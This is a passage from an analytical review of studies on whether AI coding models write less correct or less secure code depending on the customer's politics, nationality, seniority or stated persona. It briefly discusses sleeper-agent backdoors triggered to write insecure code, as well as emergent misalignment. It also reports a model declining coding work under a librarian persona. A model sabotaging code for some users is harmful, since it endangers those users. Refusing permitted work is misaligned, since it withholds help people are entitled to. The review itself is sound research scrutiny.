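All three companies stand to gain from the findings. CrowdStrike ends its article with an advertisement for its security platform. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure, and says it has invested in tools for evaluating foreign models. Hirundo sells the remedy, and by late November it had announced patches for 17 more models (Leybovich, 2026, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*). These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want the complete results and an independent test. Hirundo's findings are the easiest to check because its retrained model and the benchmark are both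 public.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

The news article on Qwen found no independent replication of Hirundo's study by 1 November 2026, and none seems to have appeared for the other two studies.

The three studies don't replicate each other either. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for the phrases mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Its list also includes "based in the USA", but it doesn't report an effect for that phrase. Booz Allen and Hirundo mainly found effects for American customers. Reacting to banned subjects is different from reacting to China's rivals, although the same training could cause both.

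Booz Allen came close to repeating CrowdStrike's test on a newer DeepSeek model. It used a PayPal task similar to the one in CrowdStrike's article and the same phrase, "for a financial institution based in Tibet", but it published no vulnerability score for Tibet. Hirundo's result for Qwen3-Coder broadly supports Booz Allen's, since both companies found worse code for American customers. However, the two tests differ in the task, the scorer and the comparison, and Booz Allen doesn't specify the size of the model it used.

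The closest independent study is *SecDrift* (2026), which tested whether naming an industry in the prompt affects the security of AI-written code. It found no significant effect. Vulnerability rates varied more between models, from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that reliably produced full programs. However, the study did not test politics. It also excluded DeepSeek-R1 from the vulnerability analysis because 56.1% of that model's responses in one condition were empty. In six categories where the study's scorer had found no vulnerabilities, human reviewers found them in 26.7% of the programs they checked. These missed flaws could have hidden a modest effect.

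A proper replication would be fairly cheap. A researcher could use 50 new tasks and generate 50 programs per task for each of two customers, such as an industrial control system in Tibet and one in the United States, for a total of 5,000 programs. Using the variances from the club example, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so the study would be very unlikely to miss a true gap of 8 points. Repeating Hirundo's comparison of the two contractors on its chosen task would require about 290 apps for each contractor to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap.

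### Why might politics affect code?

Side effects of political training are a plausible explanation for worse code, because this training clearly affects refusals. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group", and in one of Booz Allen's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a request because China has banned the movement. A model trained to refuse such requests might sometimes write worse code instead. Booz Allen describes a similar case in which MiniMax M2.5 considered a rule against military work, wrote air-defence software anyway, and made more mistakes than usual. But this is only one example, and air-defence software may simply be harder to write.

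If half-hearted compliance were the cause, models that refuse more should also show larger declines in code quality. The five models Booz Allen tested roughly fit this pattern. Their rankings on the two measures have a correlation of 0.8, but five models would show at least this much agreement by chance about 7% of the time. Among the four Chinese models, the correlation is 0.6. Qwen3-Coder had by far the largest decline, but its visible reasoning was too limited to show whether it involved politics when the model wrote worse code.

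Testing in several languages would provide better evidence. SpeechMap, a research project cited in the news article on Qwen, found that censorship in an earlier generation of Qwen models was strongest in Chinese, weaker in English and inconsistent in Finnish. If the training behind this censorship also harms the code, the gap in code quality between customers should shrink from Chinese to English to Finnish. Booz Allen ran its prompts in Mandarin as well as English but has published only the English results.

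CrowdStrike suggests a more specific mechanism, *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. Kaplan's model, for example, gave worse answers about resources and influence after training on harmful medical advice. In CrowdStrike's account, DeepSeek-R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, so that these words trigger generally negative behaviour, including insecure code.

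CrowdStrike's data could test this. The Islamic State has negative associations for almost any model, so if such associations are enough to make code worse, "run by the Islamic State" should do so in Western models too. The theory also predicts that other things would get worse along with security, such as the accuracy of the model's explanations of the code. CrowdStrike hasn't published either comparison. It does report that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses often showed even stronger biases, which suggests that training on the responses can pass the behaviour on.

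Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating code typical of a kind of customer, and politics has little to do with it. Programs for industrial equipment often run on closed networks and may have weaker protection against outside attacks. A model trained on many of them could write similar code whenever a prompt mentions an industrial control system, in Tibet or anywhere else. *SecDrift* is some evidence against this explanation, but not for DeepSeek-R1, which it had to exclude. Hirundo's comparison is better evidence against it, because both customers are defence contractors and only the country differs. Even so, the model may have learned from different kinds of code written for American and Chinese companies.

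The grammar of a prompt may also affect the security of the code. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from prompts for code, and some removals significantly changed how often models wrote insecure programs. This is a particular problem for CrowdStrike and Booz Allen because their main comparisons are between prompts with and without an added phrase, so the change in grammar could explain part of any difference they found.

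Deliberate sabotage is possible in principle. Heim mentions Anthropic research showing that developers can train a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular year, and then writes insecure code. But he finds it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers built in these particular triggers. CrowdStrike also considers deliberate training for insecure code unlikely, Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo says it can't tell from its study whether anyone intended the gap.

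The size of the effects doesn't show whether anyone intended them. In CrowdStrike's test, nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system had none of the flaws it looked for, so this would be a very unreliable method of sabotage. A saboteur might still choose a small effect to avoid detection. More tests of the code could show which customers get worse programs, but evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from the people who trained the model.

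## Evidence on user identity and stated purpose

The three company studies varied who the customer was, while research on the user has mostly come from universities. The main university study is reported in enough detail for readers to reanalyze its results.

### Eighteen descriptions of the user

Gupta and colleagues gave 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems to two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A neutral prompt contained only the problem. Another 18 prompts added the nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and seniority (junior with one year of experience, or senior with seven) of the developer the model was assisting. None of these details changes the correct solution to a contest problem.

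The descriptions affected the text around the code. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third contained at least four words in the user's native language.

Gemini solved 67.58% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 0.19 and 3.60 percentage points fewer with each developer description. Gupta and colleagues report an average of 66.04% with a description, but the 18 rates in their table average 65.9%. Only the result for the Indian, non-binary, junior developer stayed significant after correction.

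All 18 rates were lower than the neutral rate, but they were compared with the same neutral run, so this is much weaker evidence than 18 independent declines would be. About 110 problems had different outcomes under the neutral prompt and a typical description. If sampling randomness caused all of these differences, a single run has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The average gap of 1.7 points is then about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is moderate evidence of an effect.

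Security alerts showed no clear pattern. Bandit raised only 40 on more than 20,000 Gemini programs, too few to compare prompts. It raised 916 on the GPT-OSS programs, with 48 under the neutral prompt and 34 to 71 under each description. A count of 71 would be a little surprising if alerts were independent, but one program can trigger several. The tasks were also contest puzzles, which are a poor test of security.

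Gupta and colleagues chose the prompt format that drew the most references to the user's background, which probably made effects easier to find. A structured profile with fields for age and nationality, which is closer to what a chat product's memory might insert, drew fewer. The chosen format suits a test of whether an effect can occur, but the results may overstate the effect on ordinary users.

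They also generated only one program per prompt, because repeated runs in a 30-problem trial had given similar results. That trial was too small to show that variation between runs is negligible compared with a gap of one or two points.

### Comparing the descriptions with each other

Comparing junior developers with senior ones avoids the problems of a baseline that describes no user, and it replaces the single neutral run with nine runs on each side. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this comparison, but averaging the rates in their tables gives the following results:

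| Description | Problems solved, Gemini | Maintainability index, Gemini | Problems solved, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral prompt) | 67.6% | 75.6 | 36.7% |
| Junior | 65.4% | 68.2 | 40.9% |
| Senior | 66.5% | 72.5 | 41.5% |
| Brazilian | 65.6% | 69.7 | 40.7% |
| Indian | 65.8% | 71.5 | 41.2% |
| Spanish | 66.3% | 69.7 | 41.8% |
| Woman | 66.0% | 69.7 | 41.5% |
| Man | 66.1% | 70.1 | 40.9% |
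| Non-binary | 65.7% | 71.1 | 41.3% |

Gemini's solve rate was 1.1 points lower for junior developers than for senior ones. The standard error is about 0.33 points, so this gap is harder to attribute to chance than the larger gap between the descriptions and the neutral prompt. The senior developer got more correct programs in eight of the nine pairs of descriptions with the same nationality and gender. GPT-OSS also did worse for junior developers, but the gap was 0.6 points and could be due to chance.

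Gender made no visible difference to correctness in Gemini. The rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. The gap between Spanish and Brazilian developers was 0.8 points, which is weak evidence of a difference because there are three pairs of nationalities to compare. These standard errors cover only the models' randomness on these problems, so a claim about other problems would have larger standard errors.

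The one significant result in the original analysis comes from the lowest of the nine rates for junior developers, but those rates vary about as much as random sampling would produce. A general disadvantage for junior developers, plus chance, would explain the result without an effect specific to that combination of attributes.

### Did describing the user improve GPT-OSS?

The increases in GPT-OSS's success rate averaged about 4.5 points, and all 18 were significant after correction. Gupta and colleagues report this as an improvement in accuracy, but missing outputs could explain it.

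The model often reached its output limit while still reasoning. Even after retries with higher limits, 3,928 outputs were missing, 275 of them under the neutral prompt and an average of 203 under each description. The published success rates correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 1,055, so the researchers apparently counted missing outputs as failures. On average, the model produced 72 more usable outputs and solved 48 more problems with a description than with the neutral prompt. Among usable outputs, the success rate was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and 51.1% with a description.

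So the main change was that the model finished more often. The neutral prompt may have led to longer reasoning. The retries could also have played a part, since the researchers stopped them because of the cost and don't say whether every prompt got the same number. Missing outputs may also explain why Spanish developers did better than Brazilian ones with this model. The Spanish developers had about 11 fewer missing outputs per description and about 12 more solved problems.

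### Are the maintainability effects negligible?

The study's abstract calls the effects on maintainability and style "statistically significant but negligible" and puts every effect size below 0.15. This is true of the style scores but not of maintainability in Gemini's code.

The effect size, *Cliff's delta*, compares every program written with a description to every program written without one. It is the share of pairs in which the program written with a description scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. For the Spanish, female, junior developer, it was −0.52. Ignoring ties, the program written without a description had the better maintainability index in 76% of the pairs.

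By the paper's own thresholds, two of the 18 maintainability effects are large, seven medium, seven small and two negligible. These counts ignore the sign of each effect, so a value of −0.52 counts as large. The paper's discussion section describes the effects as medium to large and calls the drop in maintainability its most robust finding.

The researchers analysed maintainability with unpaired tests. Such tests usually make real effects harder to detect, so using them can't explain the large effects.

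All nine junior descriptions had lower average scores than any of the nine senior ones. If experience made no difference, this would happen in about one in 49,000 studies. However, Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written wordier, more instructional code for junior developers. A beginner might find such code easier to understand despite its lower index.

GPT-OSS showed no such effect. Its average index was 76.5 for junior developers, 76.3 for senior ones and 75.6 with the neutral prompt.

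### Names, dialects and remembered profiles

Some studies use more natural clues to the user's identity. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) varied only the user's name and age in the request, such as "Emily, age 24" or "Robert, age 71". They tested 20 identities, half of them women and half over 65. ChatGPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each built ten personal websites and ten online shops for each identity, 800 sites in total.

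Every prompt in this study named a user, so it compares users with each other. Online shops for women had fewer files and less JavaScript, and personal sites for older people were more likely to include a photo gallery. The gallery could be a reasonable guess about a personal site, but it is harder to see why a woman's shop should need less JavaScript.

For the shops, the researchers measured lines of code and numbers of files. A smaller shop may work just as well, so the result doesn't show that women got worse software. The researchers' tests also treat websites that share a name as independent, so a few unusual names could have a large influence.

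Dialect can reveal a user's identity even when the prompt doesn't describe the user. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite 314 coding tasks in that dialect. The average success rate fell from 63.2% to 56.3%. It fell from 61.5% to 25.2% for Phi-3-Small but rose from 81.8% to 82.5% for OpenAI's o1.

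Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher in the dialect when asked directly but 3.8 points lower when told to reason step by step, so neither change is very convincing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also changes the wording of the task itself, and a weak model may simply misunderstand the request.

Evidence on remembered profiles comes mostly from outside programming. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with user profiles, retrieved memories or both, and found that profiles reduced accuracy on benchmark questions the most. In one setting in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people recognised irrelevant memories in 86% of cases, compared with 6% to 38% for language models, and more capable base models did worse.

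*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that a remembered profile significantly changed scores on emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models. Nearly all of those scores fell, but GPT-OSS was an exception. The coding results also have an exception, but because the programs are missing, it is hard to know whether the two have anything in common.

A profile can also change a model's output just by adding text. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much content-free additions changed the models' reasoning on open-ended questions. Facts about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, changed it more than the content-free additions did. A coding study could use the same control.

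### Giving the persona to the model

In their librarian experiment, Salomon and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model that it was the librarian, which changes the role it should play. Gupta and colleagues changed only the model's audience, by telling it that it was helping a particular developer.

Each persona was a biography several paragraphs long. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 12 tasks five times per persona. The librarian persona sharply lowered the share of tests that Claude's code passed, and 55 of Claude's 60 answers with that persona included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers, and its average share of tests passed fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

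A persona describing a minimalist engineer whose code is usually shorter than his teammates' made Claude's answers 30% shorter, and one describing an engineer who likes structure made them 16% longer. Neither persona improved correctness, but scores were already close to the maximum.

The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, but they defined what counted as a disclaimer only after noticing disclaimers in the answers. The difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) in a further analysis that allowed for similar results within tasks. That analysis has little statistical power because there were only 12 tasks. The disclaimers are hard to dismiss because they appeared in most answers on every task.

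It is debatable whether Claude did anything wrong, since a company that deploys a library assistant may be happy for it to turn down programming work. If the prompt had described the user as a librarian, refusing to write code would have been much harder to defend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how models treat librarians. To test that, a researcher could use the same biography to describe the user and compare the results with those for an equally long biography of, say, a museum curator.

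### Stated purpose

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same coding tasks with the stated purpose varied between coursework, a prototype, a hobby and a production system. Existing studies of customers and industries don't test this, because neither determines what the code is for. A banking app, for example, could be a student's coursework or a bank's prototype.

Such a study would need a specification that keeps the security requirements equal. Suppose two prompts ask for a login page that will be open to the public and store real passwords, but one is labelled "for my university course" and the other "for my employer". A careful reviewer should expect the same protection in both. If the coursework version is weaker, the label has outweighed the stated facts.

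### Flaws in neighbouring code

A coding agent also sees text that wasn't written for the current task. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 96 web applications in folders that already contained up to five finished ones. The new applications didn't depend on the old ones. The researchers made secure and insecure versions of the old applications and attacked the new applications.

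When the old applications had flaws that could also occur in the new one, the share of new programs that worked and resisted the attacks fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents. When the old applications were secure, the share rose by 4.4 points. Flaws that didn't apply to the new task had small effects that varied in direction between agents, even though the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had strengthened the effect of applicable flaws.

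So the agents mostly reproduced specific patterns from their insecure surroundings that fitted the task, rather than becoming generally careless. Results from real C and C++ projects, where agents had to rely on the surrounding code, support this. The share of secure programs was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. When asked afterwards, the agents attributed about three quarters of their vulnerable choices to following such code.

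This makes a large effect from a club's name less likely, because the name contains no code to copy, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Each agent wrote three programs per task. With the variances from the club example, the standard error for one agent would be about 2.6 points, so a 4-point shift could easily go unnoticed.

### Why would the user's identity matter?

Adapting to the user's apparent skill best explains the gap between junior and senior developers. Gemini mentioned the user's experience in about a quarter of its answers, and its maintainability scores differed sharply by experience. GPT-OSS mentioned experience in only 0.1% of its answers, although it often did so in its reasoning, and its maintainability scores hardly differed. Two models are too few to establish the link. A direct test would add "write this so that a beginner can follow it" to the neutral prompt and check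 whether the same decline appears.

Prompt length can't explain the gap between the junior and senior descriptions, because they are almost the same length. It could explain part of the difference between the neutral prompt and all the others.

Writing in another language plausibly contributed to the lower maintainability scores. Gemini's scores fell further for Brazilian and Spanish developers than for Indian ones. They also fell less for non-binary developers, who received answers with about half as many references to the user's background. But GPT-OSS wrote in the user's native language in about a quarter of its answers without a drop in maintainability, so foreign text alone doesn't seem to be enough to lower the scores.

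Language could still affect the quality of comments. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that 81% of one model's code comments were correct in English, compared with 11% in Chinese.

The effect on the program itself is less predictable. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) found gaps of 2.7% to 15.6% between the best and worst prompt languages for closed models. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), Chinese prompts led to more correct Python programs than English ones on the same tasks. In both studies the whole request was in another language, which is a much bigger change than a Portuguese greeting. Adding "answer in English" to every prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

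If stereotypes about competence were the cause, we would expect differences between men and women with the same stated experience. The Gemini results show almost no such differences in correctness. The best evidence for a stereotype is that the women's online shops had less JavaScript, since those prompts contained no information about skill. That study didn't check whether the shops worked, so there is still little evidence that stereotypes make code less correct or less secure.

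### When is adapting to a junior developer a service?

Code that suits an expert can be a poor choice for a beginner. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) argues that people may struggle to debug and safely use code that is far above their level, and that a senior developer's complex code can slow down junior colleagues who later maintain it. *Personalizing LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2026) reports that 14 novices considered a personalised assistant's explanations clearer, and concludes that models need explicit guidance on how to personalise.

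An explanation in the user's own language may help too. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners who grew up without English understood 68% of programming task descriptions, compared with 88% for those who grew up with English only. The two groups showed no such difference in understanding the code itself. This suggests translating the explanation and leaving the code unchanged.

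Adapting code to the user makes it worse when the program works less often or leaves out a security check. The 1.1-point drop in correctness on contest puzzles, if it is real, therefore hurts junior developers. Errors are also more serious for someone with one year of experience, who is less likely to notice them.

The lower maintainability index is harder to judge, because the extra length could come from clear intermediate steps, which may help a junior developer, or from needless branches, which make later work on the program harder for everyone. A researcher could find out by asking junior developers to fix a bug or add a feature in both versions, without telling them which is which, and recording how often they succeed and how long they take.
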